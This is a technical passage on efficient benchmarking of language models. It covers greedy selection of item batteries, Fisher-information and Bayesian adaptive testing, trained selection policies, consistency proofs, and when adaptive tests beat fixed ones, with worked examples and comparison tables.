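Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published this result in 1978. The guarantee is 75% for two items and 64% for fifty. No efficient algorithm can improve on 1 − 1/e for monotone submodular functions in general, unless P = NP.

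A small example shows how greedy selection can lose information. Suppose a model is equally likely to belong to any of six grades, and it passes an item if its grade is at or above the item's threshold and fails otherwise. Greedy selection first picks the item that splits the grades into two groups of three, which gives 1 bit. The second item can then only split one of those groups into one and two, which brings the total to 1.46 bits. The best pair of items splits the grades into three groups of two and gives 1.58 bits, so greedy selection gets 92% of the optimum. Krause and colleagues tested greedy selection on choosing up to five of 16 sensor locations, a problem small enough to find the true optimum, and it always got at least 95% of that optimum.

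Evaluators can use the same argument to check any finished battery, even one chosen by hand. The best battery can't beat it by more than the sum of the k largest gains still available from unselected items. For large sensor placements, Krause and colleagues found that this limit can be much tighter than the general one.

The 63% is a share of the bits, and for a normally distributed ability, each bit lost doubles the remaining standard deviation. If the best battery gives 3 bits, it cuts the standard deviation to an eighth. A battery with 63% of that information gives 1.9 bits and leaves 27% of the standard deviation, more than twice what the best battery leaves.

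More importantly, F and OPT come from the evaluator's own statistical model. If that model is wrong, greedy selection gets at least 63% of the best score on the wrong objective. Smola points out that all such guarantees apply to the estimated correlations, which on BenchPress were too unreliable for any selection method to beat random selection. Greedy selection can even make the problem worse, because it picks items with high estimated gains and so tends to pick those whose quality the evaluator has overestimated.

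### Weaker guarantees for other objectives

Mutual information between selected and unselected tests is submodular too, but it isn't monotone. It is zero when the battery is empty and again when it contains every test, because no tests are left to predict. For two benchmarks that correlate at 0.9, the mutual information is 1.2 bits when one is selected and zero when both are.

Krause and colleagues handle this by dividing the floor into a grid so fine that even 2k sensors would fill only a small part of it. Up to 2k sensors, adding one lowers the mutual information by at most a small ε, and greedy selection reaches at least (1 − 1/e)(OPT − kε). An evaluator can't divide 57 exam subjects into a finer grid. For a fixed list of benchmarks, Smola reports no known guarantee that ordinary greedy selection reaches a constant share of the optimum. A randomised version reaches 1/e of the optimum,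 about 37%, on average.

Explained variance, by contrast, never falls as benchmarks are added, but it isn't submodular, because two benchmarks can explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately. Its guarantee therefore depends on the correlations. Facility location keeps the full 63% guarantee, because a new benchmark helps only where it is a better stand-in than any already selected, and this becomes harder as the selection grows.

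### When some tests cost more

If tests have different prices, the natural change is to pick the affordable item with the largest gain per dollar, but this can produce a far worse battery than the budget allows. Suppose the budget is $500, and the pool has a quiz question that gives 0.01 bits for $1 and an agent task that gives 0.5 bits for $500. The quiz question has ten times the gain per dollar, so it is picked first, which leaves $499, too little for the agent task.

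One remedy is to compare the finished battery with the best single item within the budget and keep the better of the two. For a monotone submodular objective, this guarantees half of 1 − 1/e, or 32% of the optimum. Krause and colleagues describe a more thorough version that restores the 1 − 1/e factor by starting a separate greedy run from every set of up to three items, which for a pool of 1,000 means about 167 million runs. *Nearly-linear Time Algorithms for Submodular Maximization* (Ene and Nguyễn, 2017) gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the same factor, with a number of computations that grows only slightly faster than the size of the pool.

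Prices also make it more important to define the unknown properly. A pass/fail run on an agent task gives at most one bit, the same as a multiple-choice question that costs a cent. If the response model has a single ability for both, selecting by gain per dollar will fill the battery with multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who cares about agentic work needs to model it as a separate ability or include the agent tasks among the scores to predict.

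### Spreading the difficulties

How informative a pass/fail item is depends on the ability being measured. The evaluator doesn't know that ability in advance, so a fixed battery has to be informative on average over the prior.

The best fixed battery depends on whether the evaluator averages the Fisher information over the prior or averages its logarithm. Fisher information adds up over items, so an evaluator who maximises its average will choose the single best difficulty for all fifty items, however wide the prior. Such a battery measures models of average ability very well and extreme ones hardly at all. Averaging the logarithm penalises this, because the logarithm falls steeply as the information approaches zero. The average logarithm is also closer to the expected information gain, because the entropy of a normal posterior depends on the logarithm of the information.

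Here are the standard errors from two batteries of fifty Rasch items. The last two rows give the geometric mean of the standard error over a normal prior centred on zero. This mean ranks batteries in the same order as the average logarithm of the standard error.

| Target model's ability | All 50 items at difficulty 0 | 25 items at −2 and 25 at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
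| 4 or −4 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Prior with standard deviation 1 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Prior with standard deviation 3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Under this criterion, the best battery puts all its items at one difficulty if the prior's standard deviation is below about 1.7, and uses more than one difficulty if it is above that. Chaloner and Larntz, in *Optimal Bayesian Design Applied to Logistic Regression Experiments* (1989), studied a harder version of the problem, in which both the slope and the position of the curve are unknown. They also found that a wider prior calls for more distinct levels.

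For a model of ability 0, the spread battery provides only 42% as much information as the concentrated one, because every item is two units too easy or too hard. An evaluator who knows roughly how good the model is should therefore narrow the prior before choosing items.

### Subsets from reference models' answers

The best-known fixed subsets for language models are built from a table of reference models' answers. Anchor Points (2024) represents each item by the list of reference models' scores on it. It groups items with similar lists into clusters, runs one central item per cluster, and weights each answer by the size of the item's cluster. This is close to facility location, since both methods choose the battery so that every item has a similar one in it. tinyBenchmarks (2024) instead clusters items by their fitted response-model parameters, using 319 reference models.

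metabench (2025) puts the advice about spreading difficulties into practice. It divides the range of the reference models' abilities into bins and picks the item with the most Fisher information in each. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets from Fisher information for their safety benchmarks. metabench shrank a collection of six benchmarks to less than 3% of its size, but it had answers from more than 5,000 models. For a new or private benchmark, nobody has a table like that.

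### Choosing items by their content

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) works without the table by choosing items based on their content. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or social-science knowledge it demands. The method compresses these ratings to three dimensions, clusters the items, and runs one item from each cluster. It then predicts the full score by combining two estimates. The first is the model's average score on the chosen items, weighted by cluster size, and the second comes from 16 small regressions, one per scale, that predict from an item's ratings whether the model would pass it. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, replaces GPT-4o with a small network trained to imitate its ratings.

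They tested both on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks have 28,659 items. The 95 most recent of 395 models served as target models, and the tinyBenchmarks method could learn from the other 300. The average error in the predicted score, in percentage points, was:

| Share of items run | Random | tinyBenchmarks | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (about 72 items) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
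| 0.5% (about 143) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% (about 287) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% (about 573) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Selecting items using only ratings of the questions can work as well as using the answers of 300 models, which is impressive. But the gain over random selection is mostly within the noise, except at the smallest size. Bean and colleagues report an 18-fold saving in setup costs because 16 ratings per item replace 300 answers, but random selection has no setup cost. Rating the whole leaderboard takes about 459,000 calls to GPT-4o. An evaluator could instead increase the random sample from 72 items to 143, which gives a lower error than Scales++ with 72. If all calls cost the same, as the paper assumes, the extra items would cost less than the ratings until the evaluator had tested about 6,400 models.

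The Lite version largely removes this objection, since it annotated the leaderboard in under 20 minutes. The ratings are also more worthwhile when running an item costs much more than rating it, as with long agent tasks, but neither of the paper's test sets includes such tasks.

Bean and colleagues also tested Scales++ on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that had no public table of answers to individual items. Scales++ was designed for benchmarks without such a table. On six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, it had an error of 3.5 points with 1% of the questions, against 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2. Scales++ beat random selection at every size they tried, though six models is a small sample.

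The facility-location method of Yao and colleagues also selects prompts by content, but it needs a few reference models with known scores to tune one setting. They feed the prompt, the correct answer and details such as unit tests into a text-embedding model, compare the resulting vectors and select prompts greedily. Almost any prompt is slightly similar to almost every other, so the first few picks would capture nearly all of the objective and the later gains would be tiny. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only each prompt's closest neighbours and set the other similarities to zero. If they keep too few neighbours, nearly every candidate has the same gain and the order of selection is largely arbitrary, so they tune the number on the reference models.

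### Feature selection and regression

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) works directly from the table of answers, without a response model. Each item is a feature, the full benchmark score is the quantity to predict, and the reference models are the data points. This makes choosing a battery an ordinary statistical problem with decades of existing methods.

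They select items with a greedy rule called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. An item's relevance is the mutual information between its answers and the full score across the reference models. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the battery. The rule adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. It is fast, but it compares items only in pairs and has no 63% guarantee. A ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting, then predicts the full score from the answers. The best version for pass/fail items also uses pairs of answers, so passing two particular items can raise the predicted score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

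The pass/fail data came from 13 benchmarks on two public leaderboards. On the seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 30 reference models and batteries of 10% of the items, the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points were:

| Target models | Relevance–redundancy rule | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the reference models | 1.93 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 3.54 |
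| From a model family absent from the references (six benchmarks) | 1.92 | 2.61 | 5.43 | 3.34 |
| Top 30%, with references from the bottom 70% | 8.58 | 4.10 | 10.11 | 3.84 |
| Top 30%, with references from the bottom half | 11.36 | 4.28 | 11.69 | 3.82 |

On models like the references, the new method has clearly lower error than tinyBenchmarks and ranks the models more accurately. Part of the improvement comes from the regression. When Bowyer and colleagues tried 10,000 random batteries, kept the best and applied the same regression, the error was 2.31, slightly below that of tinyBenchmarks. The selection rule accounts for the rest of the improvement. However, the new method needs enough reference models. With only 15, tinyBenchmarks had lower errors.

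The advantage is also smaller for scores that aren't pass or fail. On summarisation tasks, the rule didn't consistently find better batteries than the random search. On coding tasks, where the score was the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts, Anchor Points with the new regression clearly did best for batteries of 10% and 15%.

The predictions were only slightly worse for a new model family, but they were much worse for much stronger models. The rule favours items of medium difficulty for the reference models, and a far better model may pass nearly all of them, so the items barely distinguish it from other strong models. The regression contributed at least as much to the problem, because the best random battery did just as badly with it, at 11.18. In the bottom two rows, random selection with a plain average beat every method that chose items using the reference models' answers.

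The reference models serve as the prior here, and a prior centred on weaker models leads to items that are too easy for the model being tested. This is likely to happen with a new frontier model. Adding harder items only partly solves the problem, because when every reference model fails an item, evaluators can't tell from their answers whether it is slightly too hard for those models, far too hard, or broken.

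## Choosing each test after the last answer

If an evaluator calibrates a fixed battery on weak models and then tests a strong one, they learn that the items were too easy only after running all of them. With an adaptive test, they learn this within a few items, because they update their beliefs after each answer, before choosing the next item.

The evaluator starts with a prior over the target model's ability, rates every item in the pool by how much it should help estimate that ability, runs the highest-rated item, and updates the prior with the result. The evaluator then rates the remaining items again and repeats the process until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

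### Five answers from one model

Suppose the prior is standard normal and the pool has Rasch items of every difficulty. The evaluator always runs the item whose difficulty matches the most probable ability so far, since a Rasch item is most informative there. To find that ability, set the slope of the log posterior to zero, which gives

θ = (number of passes) − (number of passes expected at ability θ)

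The approximate standard deviation is 1/√(1 + Σ p(1 − p)), where the 1 comes from the prior and the sum is over the items given so far.

The first item has difficulty 0, and the model passes. At an ability of 0.40 the chance of that pass is 0.60, and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, so 0.40 solves the equation. The item's information there is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the standard deviation is 1/√1.24 = 0.90. (Both are within 0.01 of the exact posterior mean and standard deviation.)

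The second item has difficulty 0.40, and the model fails. The most probable ability drops to 0.07, where a model would pass 0.93 of the two items on average, against one actual pass. The standard deviation falls to 0.82. With a pass, another pass and a fail on the next three items, the whole test looks like this:

| Item | Difficulty | Result | Most probable ability | Approximate standard deviation |
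|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Fail | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.07 | Pass | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.35 | Pass | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.61 | Fail | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Each answer moves the estimate by about half the new variance, so the steps shrink from 0.40 for the first item to 0.22 for the fifth. The final standard deviation is, to two decimal places, the lowest that five Rasch items could produce. Five items at difficulty 0 would have worked just as well for this model because its ability turned out to be close to the prior mean.

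### Four ways to rate the candidates

With Rasch items and a roughly symmetric posterior, most sensible rules choose an item whose difficulty is near the middle of the posterior, so they would produce much the same sequence of items. Their choices can differ when the items also vary in discrimination.

There are two candidates for the first item, under the same standard normal prior. Item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.3, and item B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 3.

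| Rule | What the evaluator computes | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum information | Fisher information at the current estimate, here 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Averaged information | Fisher information averaged over the posterior | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Expected posterior variance (lower is better) | Variance after a pass and after a fail, weighted by their probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Expected information gain | Uncertainty about the answer minus the part due to chance, in bits | 0.20 | 0.34 |

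The maximum-information rule narrowly selects A, and the other three rules clearly select B. A model whose ability is exactly 0 would nearly always fail B, so B gives little information at that ability. But the evaluator doesn't know that the ability is 0, and about a quarter of the prior lies between 0.5 and 1.5, where B gives at least 1.3 units of information, three times A's maximum.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the estimate is 1 after a few lucky passes and the true ability is −1. At the estimated ability, an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 4 gives sixteen times as much information as a Rasch item of the same difficulty, but at the true ability it gives about a twentieth as much.

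Maximum information is also hard to apply at the start of a test if the evaluator uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the ability at which the observed answers are most probable. If the model has passed everything so far, no finite ability maximizes the likelihood, since a higher one always fits better. To get around this, Chang and Ying run harder and harder items until the first fail, or easier and easier ones until the first pass. A prior avoids the problem because it keeps the estimate finite whatever the answers are.

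Averaging the information can overrate very sharp items, because the average grows roughly in proportion to discrimination, without limit, although a pass or fail can never yield more than one bit. The last two rules avoid this problem because they are based on what the evaluator would believe after each possible answer. Expected posterior variance is the natural choice for an evaluator who will report a single ability and wants a small squared error. Expected information gain also works when the unknown is a category. Liu, Ying and Zhang (2013), in *A Rate Function Approach to the Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cognitive Diagnosis*, describe tests in which the unknown is the list of skills that a person has. Fisher information doesn't apply to such a list because the list isn't a continuous quantity, but its expected entropy is easy to calculate.

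Computing time used to be a good reason to prefer maximum information. *Some New Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing* (Veerkamp and Berger, 1994) reported that, on a personal computer with a bank of 200 items, averaging over all abilities took about nine seconds per choice, while maximum information took a tenth of a second. A recent implementation of expected information gain takes less than a tenth of a second for 200 items and five abilities.

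### How much the rule matters in simulations

Veerkamp and Berger simulated 60-item tests with banks of 200 and 400 items, at seven abilities from −3 to 3, using a response model that allowed for lucky guesses. Choosing the item with the highest average information over all abilities, weighted by how well each ability explained the answers, worked better than choosing the item with the most information at the maximum-likelihood estimate. The differences were largest at extreme abilities and shrank as the test went on. However, maximum information did about as well as averaging when they replaced the maximum-likelihood estimate with the posterior mean under a flat prior.

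*Bayesian item selection criteria for adaptive testing* (van der Linden, 1996) used a 300-item bank and recommended, for short tests, a rule that predicts the posterior after each possible answer. The rule did very well on squared error at the more extreme abilities. *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2026) also found that a Bayesian method helped most at the extremes, in a study with three abilities.

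Veldkamp (2010), in *Bayesian Item Selection in Constrained Adaptive Testing Using Shadow Tests*, found much smaller differences between selection rules. He simulated a 50-item adaptive version of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, drawing on a pool of 753 items under 94 constraints on matters such as content and word count. The rules differed slightly after ten items and hardly at all beyond twenty, and they mostly selected the same items in a different order. The exception was Owen's rule, which did worse because Veldkamp's version accepted any item of roughly the right difficulty, even if it discriminated poorly between test takers.

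Veldkamp suggests that van der Linden's larger gains came from the prior, which used background information about each test-taker. This explanation is plausible. If it is right, evaluators of AI models, who usually know a lot about a new model's predecessors, could get much of the benefit by centring the prior on the previous version's ability, whichever rule they use to select items.

*On the Consistency of Bayesian Adaptive Testing under the Rasch Model* (Yang, Wei and Chen, 2024) reports the most striking result in favour of Bayesian rules. Its method chooses each item to minimise the expected loss after the next answer, which for squared error means minimising expected posterior variance. In 30-item simulations, it was about as accurate after ten items as maximum information was after twenty. But the comparison changed both the selection rule and the ability estimator, because the maximum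 information method used a form of maximum likelihood to estimate ability. The simulated abilities also followed a normal distribution, which suits a normal prior. Maximum information did better at extreme abilities, probably because the prior pulled the Bayesian estimates towards the middle.

These studies suggest that the estimator and the prior matter more than the rule for choosing items. The choice of rule will rarely matter with fifty multiple-choice questions, but an evaluator who can run only ten agent tasks should probably use one of the Bayesian rules, since they add almost no overhead.

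### Several abilities at once

When a benchmark draws on several skills, ability becomes a vector θ, and each item has a vector a of discriminations, one per skill. The chance of a pass is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵀθ + d)))

where d sets how easy the item is. The item's Fisher information is now the matrix p(1 − p)aaᵀ. Fink and colleagues describe the standard rule, due to the psychometrician Daniel Segall. Add the matrices of all items so far to the inverse of the prior covariance, call the total M, and run the item that makes the determinant of the new total largest. This is D-optimality again, applied one item at a time. It shrinks the volume of the region where the abilities probably lie.

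Let V = M⁻¹, which is approximately the current posterior covariance. Adding an item multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)aᵀVa

The evaluator therefore wants an item with an uncertain outcome (p near one half) that tests a combination of skills in which the model's ability is still poorly known.

Suppose the two skills are coding and mathematics, each with a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The target model answers five coding items, each with discrimination 1 and a 50% chance of a pass. The variance for coding falls to 0.44. Because the skills are correlated, the variance for mathematics also falls, to 0.80, even though the model hasn't answered a mathematics item. Another such coding item would multiply the determinant by 1.11 and a comparable mathematics item by 1.20, so the test switches to mathematics.

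The determinant does not weight skills by their importance to the evaluator. If only coding matters, the evaluator should minimise the posterior variance for coding, and a mathematics item is then useful only if it provides information about coding.

The rule also treats the discriminations and difficulties as known. Fink and colleagues instead average the determinant over many plausible values of the abilities and item parameters. They tested this on a pool of 300 items, with tests of 30 and 60 items and 250 to 1,000 people for calibration. Their version consistently had smaller errors and less bias than the usual one. Even 250 is several times the number of reference models in most language-model studies, so allowing for uncertain item parameters may matter more there.

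### Looking further than one step

Every rule so far is myopic, meaning that the evaluator picks the item that looks best for the next answer and ignores what it would make possible afterwards.

Choosing each test only for the information it is expected to give immediately can yield less information overall than planning ahead. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak and can use only one of three tool interfaces, each equally likely. A strong model passes a task presented through its own interface, and every other attempt fails. The evaluator can also use a run to check which interface the model uses. The check alone gives no information about strength, so a myopic evaluator with two runs tries the task through two different interfaces, which yields 0.46 bits on average. Running the check first and then the task through the right interface yields one full bit.

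Planning matters much less in the Rasch example. A Rasch item can give at most 0.25 units of information, so five can give at most 1.25, and the myopic choices already gave 1.23 at the final estimate.

Planning ahead is more valuable when items differ in discrimination. A myopic rule tends to use the most discriminating items early, when the evaluator has little idea which difficulty to choose. Chang and Ying recommend starting with less discriminating items and saving the most discriminating ones until the estimate is good enough to guide the choice of difficulty. In their simulations, squared errors were lower when items were given in ascending order of discrimination than in descending order.

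Full planning means working backwards from the last item through every possible history of items and answers. A pool of 1,000 items allows about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ different sets of five items with their results. Yang and colleagues call the exact calculation impractical and plan only one step ahead.

Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2025) prove in *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* that a myopic rule, which chooses each item for its immediate expected reward, earns at least half the expected reward of the best plan under two conditions. First, being given the answer to the item the myopic rule would choose, without having to ask it, must not reduce the total reward available, including the reward from that answer. Second, an evaluator who already has an extra answer must have no more reward left to gain than one without it. Both conditions are plausible when the reward is the total reduction in variance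 from a fixed number of items. The second is likely to fail when the aim is to reach a set precision with as few items as possible, because an extra answer then brings the end of the test closer. The guarantee is weak because it allows the evaluator to lose up to half the best possible reward, but the measured losses are smaller.

### Training a policy before the test

A policy is a rule that maps everything seen so far to the next item. The evaluator can train a neural network to act as the policy before the test, using simulated test-takers, rather than plan during the test. Foster and colleagues did this in 2021 with Deep Adaptive Design, which trains a network to maximise the information from a whole sequence of experiments. The slow computation happens once, during training, so in the real test the network only takes the history as input and outputs the next item.

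Li and colleagues apply the idea to pass/fail items. Their simulator draws abilities from the prior and generates answers from the response model. The network receives a penalty of one for every item that leaves the variance of the target abilities above 0.16, which rewards finishing in fewer items. It learns to predict the total future penalty after each possible choice and selects the item with the smallest predicted penalty. As in Deep Adaptive Design, the network encodes each item-answer pair separately and sums the encodings, because the order of the answers doesn't affect the posterior.

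The trained policy reached the target precision with 13% to 23% fewer items than the alternatives. In simulations with 200 items and five abilities, three of which were of interest, it took 22.4 items on average, while selecting items by expected information gain took 25.8. On a real cognitive test of 57 items, using the recorded answers of 730 people, the policy took 11.1 items and the best myopic rule took 14.2. On school tests in English and mathematics, the figures were 20 and nearly 26.

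Not all of this advantage comes from planning ahead. In each experiment the network was trained only on the abilities that counted, whereas the myopic rules chose items to measure all of them. On the cognitive test, only general ability counted, but the myopic rules also chose items for five narrower skills such as working memory. A fairer comparison would use a myopic rule that minimises the variance of general ability alone, which Li and colleagues did not test. Accuracy also differed less than test length. After 20 items, estimates of general ability correlated at 0.958 with those from the full test under the trained policy, and at 0.950 under expected information gain.

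Training the network for the cognitive test took about a day on one graphics processor, and choosing each item during the test took 0.03 seconds. The network has one output per item, so a new pool of items requires retraining. For agent tasks that cost hundreds of dollars each, saving three runs per model would soon cover the cost of training. For multiple-choice questions, running a few more would be cheaper than training the network.

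### Does the estimate reach the true ability?

Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it converges to the true value as the number of answers grows. The usual proofs assume independent answers. In an adaptive test, earlier answers determine which items come later, so those proofs don't apply directly.

Chang and Ying prove that, for Rasch items and maximum-likelihood estimates, choosing each item for maximum information gives a consistent estimate of ability when items of every difficulty are available. After n items, the variance of the estimate is approximately 4/n, the same as if the evaluator had known the ability from the start and matched every item to it. Choosing the early items from poor estimates therefore makes no difference to the variance in the long run.

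*Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2015) proves that the ability estimate is consistent under any selection rule, if the item parameters stay within fixed bounds. Its response model covers multiple-choice items with any number of options, and with two options it reduces to the two-parameter model. The proof relies mainly on the evaluator choosing each item before seeing its answer. Under any rule, the difference between the answer (1 or 0) and the chance of a pass therefore averages zero, given everything that came before. These differences mostly cancel over a long test, while the information keeps growing.

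Yang and colleagues state the Bayesian version for the Rasch model. They assume that the ability and the difficulties lie in bounded ranges and that the prior density is positive and bounded over the whole range of abilities. The posterior mean and median then converge to the true ability under any adaptive rule, even if the prior density there is low.

Their proof has a gap, however. They prove convergence for difficulties fixed in advance, then average over all the sequences of difficulties an adaptive test could produce, as if the answers to each sequence still had their ordinary Rasch probabilities. But the difficulties reveal earlier answers. Anyone who sees that the first three items in the trace had difficulties 0, 0.40 and 0.07 can tell that the model passed the first and failed the second.

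Wang and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true ability under any rule for choosing items. If abilities and difficulties are bounded, each Rasch item also adds at least a fixed positive amount of curvature to the log-likelihood, so the likelihood forms an ever narrower peak around that estimate. A positive, bounded prior can't offset this indefinitely, so the posterior also concentrates at the true ability.

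The bounds on the item parameters are necessary in the two-parameter model. Chang and Ying give an example in which the discrimination of successive items grows as the cube of their position in the test. An unlucky run of early fails can leave the estimate stuck more than one unit too low, even if the tested model passes every later item, because highly discriminating items move the estimate only in tiny steps. If discrimination instead shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total information never exceeds 0.42, so the estimate can't converge either.

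The selection rule also matters when there are many unknown abilities. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) covers tests in which two contestants compete and the chance of winning depends on the difference between their abilities. It proves that the posterior converges if the rule keeps sampling every pair. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that stops running some comparisons because they look uninformative.

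A consistent estimate can still converge slowly if the pool lacks suitable items. If a model's ability is four units above the hardest item in a Rasch pool, each answer gives at most 0.018 units of information. The estimate would still converge in an endless test, but the evaluator would need fourteen times as many items as with well-matched ones, and a real benchmark may not have that many.

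## When adapting can beat a fixed battery

An adaptive test can beat the best fixed battery only if some possible answer would change which item the evaluator should run next. If scores are normally distributed with known covariances and the aim is to predict them accurately, no answer changes that choice. With pass/fail items the answers do matter, but how much they matter depends largely on how well the evaluator knew the model's ability before the test.

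### Normally distributed scores

Under the Gaussian score model, the variance left in the score on an unrun benchmark is v − cᵀK⁻¹c, which depends on the covariances but not on the target model's scores. The same is true of the covariances between prediction errors, and therefore of any criterion computed from them, such as explained variance, the determinant or mutual information.

Suppose an evaluator always runs a chemistry benchmark first, then law if the model scored above average and history if it scored below. Each branch ends with a particular pair of benchmarks, and that pair leaves the same variances as if the evaluator had chosen it in advance. If chemistry and law have an explained variance of 34, chemistry and history have 30, and the branches are equally likely, the adaptive rule averages 32. Running chemistry and law every time gives 34. With more branches, the rule's explained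 variance is still an average over fixed sets, so it can't exceed that of the best set. Krause and colleagues point out that, with a fixed covariance, choosing thermometer locations as the readings come in has no advantage over choosing them all beforehand.

Facility location also uses only the correlations, so an evaluator who selects whole benchmarks by any of the criteria compared earlier can fix the list in advance. The argument fails if the criterion depends on the scores themselves. For example, an evaluator looking for a model's weakest subject should test related subjects after a poor algebra score and unrelated subjects after a good one. The two choices may leave the same total variance but differ in how likely they are to find the weakest subject.

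### Uncertain covariances

Evaluators estimate covariances from reference models and can get them wrong. Early scores may then show which of several candidate covariances is right, and this can change which benchmarks are worth running next.

In 2007, Krause and Guestrin, in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, proved a limit on how much this can help. Let Θ be the unknown covariance parameters, Z the scores that the evaluator wants to predict, and T the full record of an adaptive test, with the benchmarks run and their scores. Let F_θ(A) be the information that battery A gives about Z when the covariance is known to be θ. Then every adaptive policy with k tests satisfies

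I(Z; T) ≤ Σ_θ P(θ) · max F_θ(A) + H(Θ)

where the maximum is over all batteries of k tests. With m candidate covariances, H(Θ) is at most log₂ m, so four candidates allow at most 2 bits more than the average of the best batteries.

The limit follows from the result for known covariances. Information about Z can't exceed information about Z and Θ together, and the chain rule splits the latter in two:

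I(Z; T) ≤ I(Θ; T) + I(Z; T | Θ)

The first term is the information the test gives about the covariance, which is at most H(Θ). The second is the information the test would give about Z if the covariance were known from the start. With the covariance known, no adaptive policy beats the best fixed battery for that covariance.

The average on the right-hand side assumes a different battery for each covariance, so a single fixed battery generally cannot reach it. Adapting is therefore most promising when the candidate covariances need different batteries and a few early scores can distinguish between the candidates. If one candidate is almost certainly right, H(Θ) is close to zero and adapting can gain almost nothing.

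Scores from a single target model often can't show how strongly benchmarks correlate. Suppose the correlation between two benchmarks is either 0.7 or 0.5. One model's pair of scores gives only about 0.1 bits of evidence on average for distinguishing the two values, while scores from a hundred reference models give about ten. Correlations in a spatial field can be easier to estimate, because one or two parameters may govern them everywhere, and then every reading helps to estimate those parameters. For benchmarks, testing more reference models will usually improve the covariance estimates more than adapting the test of one target model.

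Krause and Guestrin turn their analysis into a procedure with two phases. In the exploration phase, the observer chooses measurements that reduce uncertainty about the covariance parameters. Once the parameters are known approximately, the observer chooses the remaining locations in advance, much as if the parameters were known exactly. Logarithmic bounds limit how many observations the exploration phase needs. Their motivating example is monitoring a river's ecological condition, and they tested the procedure on several real monitoring problems. They also extended it to covariances that vary from place to place.

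Separating the phases can waste measurements, since a reading that is good for prediction may also provide evidence about the covariance. *Nonmyopic ε-Bayes-Optimal Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* (Hoang, Low and colleagues, 2014) instead presents a method that plans several steps ahead with a prior over the covariances, so that each choice accounts for both uses. The ε is the permitted shortfall from the best possible policy. This planning is slow, so the paper also presents a version that can be interrupted at any time and still give a usable choice. With limited budgets, it outperformed the best existing algorithms on synthetic and real data.

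### Twenty pass/fail items

Unlike in the Gaussian score model, the precision of a battery of Rasch items varies with the target model's ability. The standard errors for twenty items with discrimination 1 are:

| Target model's ability | All items at difficulty 0 | Items spread evenly from −3 to 3 | Every item matched to the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
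| 3 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The last column shows the best that an adaptive test could do with suitable items at every difficulty. A real test uses its first few items to find the right range of difficulty, but this need not reduce precision much. If the first five items gave only half the maximum information and the rest were perfectly matched, the standard error would be 0.48.

At ability 3, matching the precision of twenty well-chosen items would take 111 items at difficulty 0, or about 59 items spread across difficulties. It is fairer to compare an adaptive test with a fixed battery designed for the evaluator's prior, because an evaluator who expects a model of ability 3 would not put every item at difficulty 0.

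If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, a battery at its centre loses on average about 2% of the information that perfectly matched items would give. Even for a model two standard deviations (0.6) from the centre, the battery gives 91.5% of the maximum information, so the standard error is less than 5% higher than with perfectly matched items.

The next table gives the approximate posterior standard deviation after the twenty items, as a geometric mean over the prior. The fixed battery's items are all at difficulty 0 in the first two rows and are spread from −3 to 3 in the third.

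| Standard deviation before the test | After a fixed battery | After perfectly matched items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

With a standard normal prior, even perfect adaptation would reduce the remaining standard deviation by less than 9%, and a real adaptive test would achieve less. With a prior three times as wide, the reduction could reach about 40%. Adapting item difficulty may therefore help a lot when testing an unfamiliar model, but there is little reason to do it for a minor update to a familiar one.

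Discrimination matters as much as the width of the prior, because the chance of a pass depends on a(θ − b). A test with items of discrimination 3 and a prior standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to the bottom row of the table with every ability divided by three. The fixed battery would leave a posterior standard deviation of 0.25, and perfectly matched items would leave 0.15.

A rough check is to multiply the prior standard deviation by the typical discrimination. If the product is below about 1, a good fixed battery of twenty items gets nearly all the available precision. At 3, adapting can make a big difference. The check assumes a single ability, known item parameters and a prior that is about right. If the prior is narrow but centred in the wrong place, a fixed battery can do much worse than the check suggests.

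### Guarantees for greedy adaptive tests

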